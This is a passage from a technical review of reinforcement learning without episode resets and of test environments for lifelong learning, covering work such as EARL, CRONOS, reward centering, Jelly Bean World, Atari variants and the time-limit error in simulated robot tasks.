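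Two remedies worked in simulation. One was layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the value network and evens out its estimates. The other was to adjust the weight on entropy every 100 steps, when the agent compares its average reward with that of the previous 100 steps. If the average hasn't risen, the agent uses a fixed weight, which makes its actions more varied; otherwise it uses SAC's normal, self-adjusting weight. Both remedies recovered the lost performance in Reacher and in a task where Ant runs down a corridor and tends to stop against the walls, but penalising large movements did not.

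The remedies were also tested on a real UR5 robot arm. The arm had a camera and pointed at a monitor, where it moved a cursor to keep a falling ball above a line. With the entropy remedy, the arm learned the task without resets, using the same fixed weight as in simulation. Layer normalisation led to emergency stops on every attempt, and with both remedies together the arm failed to learn. Each result comes from a single run, so the experiment shows that the entropy remedy can work on a real robot but not how reliably.

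Some tasks need no remedy. Without resets, SAC learned five other tasks with rare rewards, and adding only the entropy remedy made it fail on two of them.

### How does an agent get to practise again?

In some tasks, success prevents further practice. A robot that has closed a door can't practise closing it again until someone opens it. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* by training SAC on two simulated animals, a running cheetah and a fish that swims to a target, with resets at intervals from 1,000 to 200,000 steps. Both animals did much worse as resets became rarer.

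The cheetah's difficulty came from the learning rule. The target r + γv(s′) makes each value estimate depend on the next one, so 200,000 steps without a boundary form a very long chain of estimates in which errors can build up. Sharma and colleagues broke the chain by using r alone as the target once every 1,000 steps, as though the episode had ended there, while the cheetah kept running. By the reasoning of Pardo and colleagues, this target is wrong because more rewards do follow. It still fixed the problem, so the cheetah had needed the boundary rather than a return to the start.

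The same method didn't help the fish, because a fish at its target has to swim away before it can practise getting there, whereas a cheetah can improve its stride anywhere on an endless plain. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which the agent returns to the start but no episode boundary is marked. At each step the agent goes back with a fixed probability, and the jump isn't used in the learning update. The resets therefore affect only which experiences the agent gathers, but they can still speed up learning when rewards are hard to find.

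Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark, EARL, for robots that have to arrange their own practice. Its six simulated tasks include putting a mug in the right place, closing a door, inserting a peg and working in a kitchen. Resets come only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps, compared with every 200 to 1,000 in the usual training. EARL has two evaluation schemes:

- The deployment scheme stops the training at regular intervals and tests the current policy from the normal starting state. An algorithm's score is the sum over time of J(π*) − J(πₜ), where J is the reward a policy collects in a test, π* is the best policy and πₜ is the policy at step t. Lower is better.
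- The continuing scheme has no separate test. The score is the average reward the agent collects while it learns.

The deployment scheme suits a robot that trains in a laboratory before it is put to use, and the continuing scheme suits one that learns while in use.

Three of the algorithms were designed for learning without resets. Forward-backward RL learns one policy for the task and another for returning to the start. R3L alternates the task with a search for unfamiliar states. VaPRL sets itself a series of practice goals, beginning with easy ones. Sharma and colleagues compared them with plain SAC and with SAC given frequent resets. The final policies scored as follows in the deployment tests of three tasks, where 1 is a perfect score:

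| Method | Mug | Door | Peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAC | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward-backward RL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| R3L | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| VaPRL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| SAC with frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The special methods could replace resets for the mug and the door but not for the peg, which tended to get stuck around the hole. No method made progress in the kitchen without frequent resets.

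In the continuing scheme, however, plain SAC averaged 0.37 per step on the door over its lifetime, about the same as R3L and more than forward-backward RL, though its final policy couldn't close the door from the normal starting position. Sharma and colleagues explain that plain SAC has an incentive to reach the goal and stay there. A closed door in an unchanging world stays closed, so the agent keeps collecting reward without further effort. If a draught blew the door open now and then, the agent would have to know how to close it. Removing resets is therefore not enough to require an agent to keep learning, or even to stay competent.

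EARL also keeps occasional resets, and Meinert and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether an agent adapts when its objective changes without warning.

### Who cleans up after the agent?

In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested two large pretrained models, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, which might be expected to cope better than small networks trained from scratch. Both control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, and both had already learned from large collections of demonstrations. Wu and colleagues trained them further with PPO on 16 simulated tasks, such as putting an object on a plate. Each task lasted 80 steps. Four tasks shared each scene, so anything the arm dropped or knocked aside was still there for the next task.

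| Scene reset during training | OpenVLA success | SpatialVLA success |
|---|---|---|
| Before every task | 65 percent | 65 percent |
| Every 4 tasks | 37 percent | 25 percent |
| Every 32 tasks | 0 percent | 2 percent |

These figures come from testing the models on single tasks in fresh scenes, so they measure what the models had learned, not how untidy the test scenes were.

Wu and colleagues then restored parts of the reset separately. Returning only the arm to its usual position between tasks raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with resets every four tasks, and by 10 points with resets every 32 tasks. The demonstrations had usually started with the arm in one fixed position, so the model depended on it. A real robot can return its arm to that position without human help.

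Scattered objects were a bigger problem. Success peaked just after each scene reset and then declined as objects scattered, until some lay out of reach or on the floor. The robot could then no longer succeed and had nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues added a check between tasks that reset the scene whenever an object was out of reach. With this check, SpatialVLA's success rate rose from 14 to 64 percent, about what it had achieved with a reset before every task. The check also did best when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets, so its advantage didn't come merely from resetting more often. Training the robot to move objects back didn't help, partly because tidying was as hard to learn as the original tasks. The check relies on exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot would have to work out from its cameras.

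Rescue accounted for much of the benefit of resets in these tasks. The other effects of a reset can even be harmful, because a robot that always starts with a tidy table gets little practice with an untidy one. When objects overlapped in ways that were absent from training, SpatialVLA succeeded 64 percent of the time after training with resets every four tasks, but 55 percent after training with a reset before every task. The gap was wider when the robot had to do four tasks in a row. Training with fewer resets led to 33 percent success on the second task, compared with 18 percent for training with a reset before every task, and to about three times the success rate on the fourth.

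Sharma and colleagues had seen the same pattern in EARL's mug task. When they started the robot from positions all over the table, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37 percent of its performance, while the one trained with forward-backward RL lost 14 percent and the one trained with VaPRL lost 2 percent.

### When falling pays

An agent can also learn to exploit resets. The standard reward for Hopper, the one-legged robot, is one point per step for staying up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. Farrahi and Mahmood trained SAC on Hopper in two ways, both with the usual resets. In the episodic version a fall ended the episode, while in the continuing version the state after the reset followed the state before it as an ordinary step in a task that never ended.

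The continuing agent earned more reward per step in most runs, but less than 1,000 points between resets, which an agent in Hopper can get by standing still for 1,000 steps. It had learned to dive forward, fall, get put back on its foot and dive again. Suppose that diving earns 4 points per step and leads to a fall every 100 steps, while hopping earns 3.5 points per step for 1,000 steps. Diving has the higher average per step, even though it earns 400 points per attempt and hopping earns 3,500.

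In an episodic task, a constant reward for staying up discourages falling because a fall cuts off all future reward. In an endless stream, the reward resumes straight after the reset, so it hardly discourages falling. Farrahi and Mahmood removed this reward and subtracted 500 points for each fall instead. An agent that dives and falls every 100 steps then loses an average of 5 points per step, which is more than it earns by diving. With the new reward, continuing SAC learned to hop as well as episodic SAC.

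Wan and colleagues found similar behaviour in five walking and running tasks where a fall or a flip leads to a reset and costs 10 points. They trained each algorithm in an episodic and a continuing version, then ran both policies for 10,000 steps of the continuing version. In most cases the policy from continuing training earned more and needed more resets. SAC's two policies for Humanoid, a simulated person, show the difference most clearly:

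| Training | Reward per step | Resets in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 6.16 | 1.4 |
| Continuing | 8.01 | 163.5 |

The 10-point penalty for each fall averages only 0.16 points per step. Wan and colleagues count the continuing policy as the better one, while Farrahi and Mahmood treat Hopper's diving as the result of a faulty reward. Which view is right depends on how burdensome a reset is in practice. If a person has to lift a heavy robot onto its feet, a 10-point penalty may be far too small.

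A higher penalty for resets often made them rarer with little loss of reward. When Wan and colleagues raised it from 1 point to 100, SAC's resets in Humanoid fell from 215 to 2, and its reward, not counting the penalty, stayed at about 7.6. TD3's reward in the same task rose from 6.2 to 7.8. In Ant, however, DDPG earned less reward and needed more resets.

They also let the agent decide when to reset by adding the probability of a reset to its actions, which should have let it avoid unnecessary resets. PPO did better this way in HalfCheetah and Ant, but all four algorithms did much worse in Humanoid, where an agent must also learn to recognise when it can't get up. DDPG's final policy there reset the environment about 3,100 times in 10,000 steps and received less reward than random actions did with automatic resets.

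### Reward centering

Adding the same number to every reward in an endless task doesn't change which policy is best, since every policy's average reward shifts equally, but it can still ruin learning. When Wan and colleagues added 100 to every reward and subtracted it before comparing results, TD3 lost 96 percent of its advantage over random actions in HalfCheetah, and SAC did worse than random actions in Humanoid.

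The reason is that most of a discounted value can be a constant that says nothing about which state is better. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, divide the value of a state under a policy π into three parts:

v(s) = r(π)/(1 − γ) + (relative value of s) + (small error)

The first part of a state's discounted value depends on the policy's average reward r(π) and is the same for every state. The error term shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. In the paper's example, three states form a loop, with a reward of 3 for going from A to B and 0 for the other two moves, so the average reward is 1. With γ = 0.99, the values of A, B and C are about 101, 99 and 100. The first part is therefore 100, which a network has to learn separately for each state, and an error of 2 percent is enough to hide the differences between states. After subtracting 100, the values are about 1, −1 and 0.

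Reward centering removes most of the constant by subtracting an estimate of the average reward, R̄, from each reward. After moving from state S to S′ with reward R, the agent calculates

δ = R − R̄ + γV(S′) − V(S)

where V holds its current value estimates. It then corrects both estimates:

V(S) ← V(S) + αδ

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

Here α is the step size and η sets how fast R̄ changes relative to V. Suppose all estimates start at 0, α is 0.1 and η is 0.5. The first move from A to B gives δ = 3, so V(A) rises to 0.3 and R̄ to 0.15.

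A running average of past rewards is a simpler estimate of R̄. But algorithms such as DQN and SAC learn about one policy from experience that other policies produced, so the average reflects the wrong policy. Wan and colleagues found that it still helped these algorithms, though the rule based on δ worked better overall.

With the δ rule, adding 100 to every reward no longer did any noticeable harm. Even with the original rewards, the rule improved performance across 15 MuJoCo tasks by an average of 51 percent for DDPG, 22 percent for TD3, 158 percent for SAC and 9 percent for PPO. SAC's average is misleading because it includes a 2,273 percent improvement on Swimmer. Without Swimmer, it is about 7 percent.

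Naik and colleagues found that centred Q-learning kept its performance on small problems as γ approached 1. On Wan and colleagues' larger tasks, a high γ still hurt performance somewhat. Centring makes values easier to learn but doesn't get a stuck agent out of its situation. In HumanoidStandup without resets, SAC performed slightly worse with centring.

Subtracting the average reward also doesn't work for episodic tasks. Naik and colleagues describe an agent that loses a point on every step until it reaches a goal, which gives it a reason to get there quickly. If it subtracts the average of −1, every reward becomes 0 and it no longer has a reason to reach the goal at all.

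### Can a livelier world do the work of a reset?

In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) asked what kind of world makes learning without resets easier. In one task, an agent makes salads on a small grid. It sees only the squares around it, has to find lettuce and carrots and combine them, and earns a reward only for a finished salad. The researchers trained agents with a version of DQN, either in episodes of up to 200 steps or in one uninterrupted life, then tested both kinds on the same 100 tasks, each of which started afresh.

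The agent that trained with resets solved 12 percent of the tasks and the one without solved none. The latter often got stuck in corners or in areas without ingredients. The results were very different when new ingredients kept growing at random places during training:

| Training world | With resets | Without resets |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 12 percent | 0 percent |
| Ingredients keep appearing | 95 percent | 70 percent |

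Every agent was tested in the static world, so the gains did not come from an easier test. New ingredients put the agent in varied situations even when it was doing nothing sensible, much as a reset would. Resets still helped in the changing world, but they mattered less than the changes did.

Agents did worse when the probability of a random event at each step was 0.5 than when it was 0.1, because the more frequent events kept them from planning a long series of actions. In a harder task, where the agent had to make axes with materials from other workers, an exploration bonus for visiting unfamiliar states was no substitute for random events.

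Another approach was to make the world helpful at first. In a hunting task, some deer initially walked towards the agent, and once it had eaten those, only the deer that ran away were left. Agents trained this way did better in the original world than agents given extra rewards for intermediate steps.

These results show that an agent can still have something to learn from without resets, provided that the world keeps supplying new opportunities. They don't show that changing rules help, because ingredients that grow at random under fixed odds don't make a world non-stationary.

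### What if a mistake can't be undone?

One objection to worlds that never reset is that some mistakes are permanent. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an extreme example. One action leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 on every step forever, and the other leads to "hell", where it is always 0. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it falls one point further behind the best policy at every step. No learning algorithm can therefore be guaranteed to do well in both worlds.

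Theorists therefore usually assume that a world is weakly communicating. In *REGAL*, Bartlett and Tewari (2012) define this as a world whose states divide into two groups. Within the main group, the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. Any remaining states are transient under every policy, which means that the agent eventually leaves them for good whatever it does. A mistake in such a world may lose a lot of reward, but the agent can always get back to where the best rewards are.

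Hopper without resets fails this test. It can't stand up after a fall, so no policy leads from the fallen states to the upright ones. The upright states also aren't transient under every policy, because a Hopper that stands still never leaves them. This is why Wan and colleagues left Hopper out of their tasks without resets and gave Ant more flexible legs.

The condition is stricter than necessary. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) assumes only that the best achievable average reward is the same from every state. A robot that breaks a vase can't restore it, but if the broken vase doesn't affect later rewards, the robot can still earn the same average reward.

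The objection therefore shows that success can't be guaranteed in worlds with traps, but an agent may still learn there. It might avoid a trap by luck or because of what it learned earlier, though it can't learn from getting trapped. Experimenters can also provide a limited way out. Farrahi and Mahmood kept the resets that follow a fall and removed only the timed ones. Sharma and colleagues propose giving the agent a fixed allowance of human help. Each request uses up part of the allowance, and training ends when it runs out.

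An agent may fail to find an escape route even when one exists. HumanoidStandup is weakly communicating, but DDPG still spent most of its time near the floor. Agents also get stuck in Jelly Bean World. Researchers have also removed the resets from small games in AgarCL, a newer test world. A designer who wants to test continued learning has to check that a way out exists and that an agent has a realistic chance of finding it through ordinary exploration.

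## Where do Atari, simulated robots and 3D games fall short?

When Platanios and colleagues built Jelly Bean World, they listed seven properties that a test world for never-ending learning should have:

- Non-episodic: the agent has one life in one world, and can't bring in experience from other worlds.
- Non-stationary: experimenters can easily make the rewards change over time.
- Multi-task: the agent does best by learning many tasks and combining them, not by repeating one.
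- Multi-modal: the agent receives several kinds of input, such as vision and scent, that carry different information.
- Controllable: experimenters can easily make the world simpler or richer and start the experiment again.
- Efficient: experiments run on ordinary hardware and don't take weeks.
- Reproducible: other researchers can save, reload and repeat an experiment.

They then judged the existing environments by the first six properties. Their table has no column for reproducibility. These are their verdicts on the properties that matter most here:

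| | When does it end? | Do the rules change? | Can experimenters modify it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari and similar games | At a win or loss | No | No | Runs on small machines, but training is slow |
| Simulated robots | Some tasks never do | No | No | Varies widely |
| DeepMind Lab | At a time limit | Rewards differ between levels, physics doesn't | No | Has to draw a 3D world |
| Malmo and MineRL (Minecraft) | At a time limit, usually a very long one | No | With difficulty | 3D drawing and slow training |
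| Go, StarCraft and Dota | At a win or loss | Yes, if the opponents can change | Only slightly | Extremely high |
| Jelly Bean World | Never | Yes | Very easily | Runs on small machines |

Platanios and colleagues designed Jelly Bean World to have all seven properties, so it naturally comes out best. The table also dates from 2020, and researchers have since changed several of the environments in it.

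### Atari games end and start again

The Arcade Learning Environment lets agents play about 60 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. An episode begins in the game's opening state and often ends when the player loses the last life (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*). The mechanics and scoring stay fixed. The 2020 assessments of endings and rules are therefore correct for the standard games.

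Researchers disagree about when an episode should end. During training, some end it whenever the agent loses a life, to teach the agent to avoid dying, but Machado and colleagues recommend ending it only when the game is over. Castro (2025) points out in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that two popular software libraries end episodes at a lost life by default and two others don't. The choice can greatly affect DQN's scores.

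Atari hides little from the agent for long. Most agents repeat each action for four frames and receive a stack of four images, so the stack covers about 16 frames, or roughly a quarter of a second of play. Castro argues that Atari is still partially observable, because changing how many frames DQN skips or stacks changes its performance a lot. Reducing every reward to −1, 0 or 1, as is usual, also hides information, since the agent can't tell a reward of 1 from one of 1,000. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forager*, a paper on a newer test world, that stacking frames largely solves the problem. These positions are compatible, because a short stack recovers much of what a single frame hides. A test of lifelong learning needs important facts that stay hidden for much longer than a stack covers.

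### How much is there to learn in 128 bytes?

The Atari 2600 has 128 bytes of working memory, and a game's program takes up 4 kilobytes. Tang and colleagues compare these figures with the original DQN network, which has more than 1.7 million adjustable numbers. If each number takes up four bytes, the network is over 50,000 times the size of the console's working memory. They conclude that an agent with a memory of its own should be able to simulate these games perfectly. In that sense the agent is bigger than its world, the opposite of what the big world hypothesis describes.

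But knowing the rules of a game is not enough to play it well. Machado and colleagues note that Atari's 128 bytes of memory, or 1,024 bits, allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or more than 10³⁰⁸. No network can store a separate best action for each of them. Go has even simpler rules, yet in Koop's experiments on a small board, an agent that kept learning during the game beat one that had stopped.

Platanios and colleagues define the complexity of a world as the length of the shortest program that would earn the most reward there. They show that this program is at most a fixed amount longer than a full description of the world, roughly because a program that contains a copy of the world can search it for the best actions. For an Atari game, the copy needs only the game's few kilobytes and the console's rules, so the game counts as simple. The definition ignores computing time, so this holds even if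 the search would take longer than the age of the universe. An endless landscape is also simple by this measure if a short program generates it.

Results from longer training are more informative than the size of the memory. Machado and colleagues trained DQN on 60 games for 200 million frames each, or about 38 days of play. Between 100 million and 200 million frames, DQN's scores improved significantly in only 18 games, while those of a simpler method with hand-designed features improved significantly in 22. Progress therefore often slowed, but this doesn't mean the agents had mastered the games. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they stopped improving because they couldn't find more rewards. The comparison may also have missed some real improvements because it used only five runs of DQN per game.

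Later agents learn far faster, and Castro notes that some exceed human scores after less than two hours of play. Nothing in a standard Atari game makes what an agent has already learned out of date, even if the agent still has more to learn.

### Can an agent just memorise the game?

Neither the original Atari console nor the first version of the Arcade Learning Environment had a source of randomness. The same actions always led to the same result, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions and repeating it regardless of what was on the screen.

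Some of the researchers behind the environment wrote an algorithm called the Brute to show how well an agent could score by exploiting a game's lack of randomness. It records every sequence of actions and observations in a tree, follows the best one so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for something better. In a game without randomness, it needs to try each branch only once to know what happens there. In earlier tests, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

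Machado and colleagues then introduced sticky actions. On each frame, there is a 25 percent chance that the console repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent holds each choice for four frames, the chance that the new action has no effect at all during that time is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4 percent. This is a small disturbance for an agent that reacts to the screen, but it ruins a memorised sequence. The scores below are averages over the last 100 games in 50 million frames of training:

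| Game | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions force an agent to react to what happens but not to keep learning, because the chance of a repeated action stays the same from the first game to the last.

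### Changing the rules of an old game

Many of the original Atari games had switches for different modes and difficulty levels, and by 2017 Machado and colleagues had made these available to experimenters. In some games the switches change the dynamics or add new actions, so the 2020 verdict that Atari games can't be modified was too strong. The switches provide dozens of related games, but only the ones that the original designers included.

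In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) went further by overwriting the console's memory while a game runs. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they set the memory values that control each car's speed to the same number, so the cars drive side by side. They made 50 variations of 16 games in this way, including changes to colour, gravity, maze layout and reward.

They trained PPO on original games and then tested the frozen policies on the variations. For comparison, they also trained PPO on the variations themselves:

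| Change | Frozen policy, original game | Frozen policy, changed game | Policy trained on the changed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stands still after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: the agent can punch with only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Freeway: all cars move at the same speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |

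The Pong result is surprising because the change should, if anything, make the game easier. The agent had learned to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the original game the opponent always moves the same way, so this shortcut works and the score doesn't show it.

The difference between the last two columns is a rough guide to how much an agent could gain by learning after the rules change. It is only rough because the agents in the last column trained on the changed game from the start. The experiment didn't test how well an agent already good at one version could adapt to another. Training on the changed game also doesn't guarantee a gain. PPO scored 0 on Kangaroo without enemies and on Donkey Kong without barrels, even after training on those versions.

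Altering a game's working memory can only change what the game stores there. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch as editable code. An experimenter can move the ladders in Kangaroo, which the original game doesn't keep in working memory, or turn a bonus into a penalty. The new versions aren't exact copies, but PPO's learning curves on them are similar to those on the originals.

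The rewritten games also run much faster. On a single graphics processor, PPO can train for 100 million steps in less than an hour using images, or in less than 17 minutes when given object positions directly. The 2020 complaint about slow training no longer applies to ordinary Atari research.

It still partly applies to lifelong learning. JAXtari is fast because it runs many copies of a game at once. The speed test with images used 2,048 copies, so each ran for only about 49,000 of the 100 million steps. A lifelong agent has only one life, which can't be split among copies. Experimenters can still use parallel copies to run many separate lifetimes, for example to compare settings. But Tang and colleagues warn that training one agent on many copies can reduce loss of plasticity, and so hide one of the problems researchers want to study.

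Atari's rules are now easy to change, but someone still has to decide what to change and when. Each changed version has fixed rules, so an agent could learn it once and then stop learning.

### Simulated robots see everything

The standard robot tasks use MuJoCo and usually come from Gymnasium or the DeepMind Control Suite. In both collections, each task's physics and reward stay the same. The robots usually receive their joint angles and speeds directly, so they don't have to work out their situation from partial evidence.

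*dm_control* (2020), which describes the Control Suite, states that an agent can recover the full state from a single default observation in every task except one. In that task, the agent pushes a small mass towards a target, but the link between its controls and the direction of movement changes at random in each episode. An agent without memory can't solve this task, because it has to relearn what its controls do in every episode. The designers left it out of the standard benchmark set, although it is closer to a lifelong learning problem than the tasks they kept.

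The Control Suite's standard tasks also limit rewards to between 0 and 1 per step, so an agent can earn at most 1,000 in a test of 1,000 steps. Even a perfect agent usually can't reach 1,000, but the designers regard any score below 800 as clearly improvable. The shared scale makes results easy to compare between tasks, but an agent that scores close to 1,000 has almost nothing to gain from further learning.

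Platanios and colleagues described the robot tasks as impossible to configure. This inflexibility was partly deliberate. According to *dm_control*, the Control Suite's tasks are not meant to be modified, so that results from different laboratories stay comparable. Towers and colleagues explain that any change to how a Gymnasium environment behaves should likewise change its version number. Letting everyone alter a world makes new questions easier to study but results harder to compare, so controllability and reproducibility can conflict.

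The Control Suite's software package also includes Composer, a set of tools for building new tasks. Experimenters can use it to combine bodies and objects, add noise to sensors and vary the physics from one episode to the next. Composer can also run their code after every physics step, which would allow gradual changes within a single life, such as the rusting hinge in *Position*. The standard tasks keep the physics fixed, but the simulator does not require this.

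### The time-limit error

Many robot tasks have no natural end, but Gymnasium stops most of them after 1,000 steps. *Learning to Locomote* notes that Ant, Hopper, Walker2D and Humanoid can also end earlier, for example when the robot falls. The Control Suite's tasks officially have no final state or time limit, but its designers use 1,000-step episodes only because they can't measure the total reward of an endless run.

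The time-limit error is to learn from such a stop as if it were a termination. As an illustration, suppose a robot runs at a steady pace, earns 1 point per step and makes the same observation every time. With a discount factor of 0.99, its future reward is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100

Now suppose that a time limit stops the robot every T steps, and that the learning rule makes this error. Out of every T updates, T − 1 use the correct target of 1 + 0.99v, where v is the current estimate, and one uses a target of 1. The robot can't tell these situations apart, so its estimate settles at the average:

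v = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − 1/T) × v

| Time limit | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| 50 steps | 34 |
| 200 steps | 67 |
| 1,000 steps | 91 |
| None, or handled correctly | 100 |

An error of this size can change what the robot does. Suppose it can also throw itself forward for a single reward of 80, after which it lies on the ground and earns nothing more. Continuing to run is worth 100, so it should keep running. With a limit of 200 steps and the wrong learning rule, it values running at only 67, so it throws itself forward instead.

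Pardo and colleagues demonstrated the error on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. Each episode lasted at most three steps, often too few to reach the better goal. An agent that treated the time limit as a real ending always headed for the nearest goal. With the correct rule, an agent learned to go for the better goal from anywhere on the grid, even though it never practised for more than three steps at a time.

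The same mistake can make a fixed world appear to change. As an agent's behaviour changes, it runs out of time in different places, so its stored experience contains endings it would no longer meet. Zhang and Sutton had found that agents learned much more slowly when they kept a large store of past experience. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result on a grid with a limit of 200 steps. When they corrected the handling of time limits, the size of the store made almost no difference. An experimenter who didn't know about the error might have blamed the agent for failing to cope with change.

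The correction can also help on the standard tasks. *Learning to Locomote* reports significant improvements, particularly for Ant and HalfCheetah, which often reach the time limit. Current software makes the error easier to avoid. OpenAI Gym didn't clearly separate the two kinds of ending, but its successor, Gymnasium, reports them separately, as does the library described in *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026). That library also saves the last observation of each episode, because an automatic restart would otherwise replace it before the algorithm could estimate its value.

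Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated robot, Hopper, in episodes of only 200 steps, but because it learned correct values, it could run for a million. This worked because the millionth step of a good run is much like the two-hundredth. In such a task, a robot has little new to learn once it has found a steady stride.

### Running without looking

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, tested how much of the standard running tasks a robot can do without using any observations. In their method, each joint swings back and forth on a fixed schedule:

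qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

Here qᵢ(t) is the planned angle of joint i at time t, aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, bᵢ sets the middle of the swing, and φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θᵢ advances at one speed during one half of the swing and at another during the other half, and all the joints share these two speeds.

A search program tries different numbers and keeps those that earn the most reward over whole episodes. The experimenters could then calculate the robot's entire plan of movement before its first step. The plan is "open-loop", which means that nothing the robot observes changes it. The body still has some feedback, because a simple controller turns the planned angles into motor forces, and such a controller normally needs to know the actual angles.

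Raffin and colleagues compared this method with several learning algorithms on Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2D and Swimmer, training each learning agent for a million steps. The method has only about a dozen parameters, but it performed about as well overall as PPO, which had on average 800 times as many, and compared well with DDPG. SAC, with 27,000 times as many parameters, did better on most tasks but not on Swimmer.

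The open-loop plan can't respond to anything unexpected, so it did worse when the experimenters pushed the robots in random directions about 50 times per episode. Disturbing or disabling one of the sensors didn't affect it, but SAC's performance fell quickly. SAC had come to depend on a sensor it didn't need, since another SAC agent, trained with noise on that sensor, learned to ignore it.

The open-loop plan also worked on a real four-legged robot the size of a cat. SAC was faster in simulation, at 0.81 metres per second against the plan's 0.55. But SAC's jerky movements transferred badly to the real robot, where it managed only 0.04 metres per second and the open-loop plan reached 0.36.

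These results don't make the tasks trivial. Raffin and colleagues built in the knowledge that running is a regular, repeated movement, which the learning algorithms had to discover, and SAC's higher scores show that more reward was available. But the open-loop plan is an extreme kind of frozen agent, since it neither learns nor uses observations. If it can match PPO, then a score at PPO's level can't show that an agent needs to observe its world, let alone keep learning.

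The Brute had exposed a similar weakness in Atari. Pardo and colleagues explain why methods like the Brute can work. If a task always starts in the same state and has no randomness, the best action at each moment depends only on how much time has passed. With sticky actions or random pushes, time alone no longer determines the best action. But as long as the odds of these disturbances stay fixed, an agent that has stopped learning may still cope if it can react to what happens.

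### Does a 3D game make a bigger world?

DeepMind Lab is a collection of first-person 3D levels, many of them mazes. Its agents see only what is in front of them, so they have more reason than Atari agents to remember what they have seen. But each level has a time limit and its own fixed rewards and complexity. Khetarpal and colleagues noted in 2018 that its mazes mainly suit navigation tasks. Tang and colleagues group it with Atari and MuJoCo as worlds that an agent with a memory should be able to simulate.

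Minecraft is a better candidate. Players gather materials, make tools and build in a large landscape that a program generates. Malmo lets researchers run experiments in the game, and MineRL provides a set of tasks. Platanios and colleagues found that the time limits are typically very long and experimenters can add new tasks, but the rewards and the method of generating the landscape stay fixed. These fixed rules needn't be a serious fault if the landscape is too large for an agent to store. Khetarpal and colleagues also thought lifelong learning research could use Minecraft's complexity.

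The main obstacle with 3D games is the amount of computation they need. The computer has to draw a scene at every step, and agents need large networks and long training. Researchers have therefore turned to simpler games. NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters. Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, and Craftax is a much faster version of it. Tang and colleagues still consider NetHack and Crafter complex and slow. They find that Craftax loses much of its advantage when an agent must learn from one continuous stream of experience, because its speed, like JAXtari's, comes from running many copies at once.

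In ForageWorld, a modified version of Craftax with food, water and enemies, a version of PPO with memory learned to forage reliably, but it needed many parallel copies of the world. It also had to predict its exact position on the map during training, which required giving the learning process information the agent couldn't see.

Rich games also make failure hard to interpret. An agent might do badly in NetHack because it can't understand a message on the screen, because it never finds the stairs, or because its network has lost the ability to learn. Only the last is a failure of lifelong learning. BabyAI, a grid world that Platanios and colleagues also reviewed, gives its agents written instructions, so a low score may reflect poor understanding of language.

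Poor exploration can hide whether an agent can keep learning, even in a much simpler game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent may need thousands of actions to reach its first reward. Machado and colleagues found that DQN occasionally reached rewards there by chance but didn't learn to get them consistently. Making such a game endless wouldn't solve this, because the agent would still hardly start learning. A useful test world has to let ordinary agents learn something early on, so that a later decline is visible.

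### Opponents that change

Go, StarCraft and Dota are the only standard games that Platanios and colleagues counted as non-stationary, provided nobody makes assumptions about the opponents. An opponent that follows a fixed policy is part of a fixed world, like the computer-controlled paddle in Pong. If the opponent learns, a move that works today may fail next month. This active change is harder to prepare for than changes scheduled in advance.

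These games still end and reset. A new game of Go begins on an empty board, and an army lost in StarCraft is back to its starting size in the next match. But a long series of matches against opponents that learn has some of the continuity that a single match lacks, because the opponents remember the agent's habits and a careless opening can have consequences many matches later.

The practical difficulties are greater. Experimenters have limited control over how good an opponent is, and the experiments are usually extremely expensive. When the agent and its opponents all learn together, it is also hard to tell whether the agent's score fell because it got worse or because they got better. Experimenters can test old copies of the agent against the same opponents, but this makes the experiments even more expensive.

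### How much is the simulator's fault?

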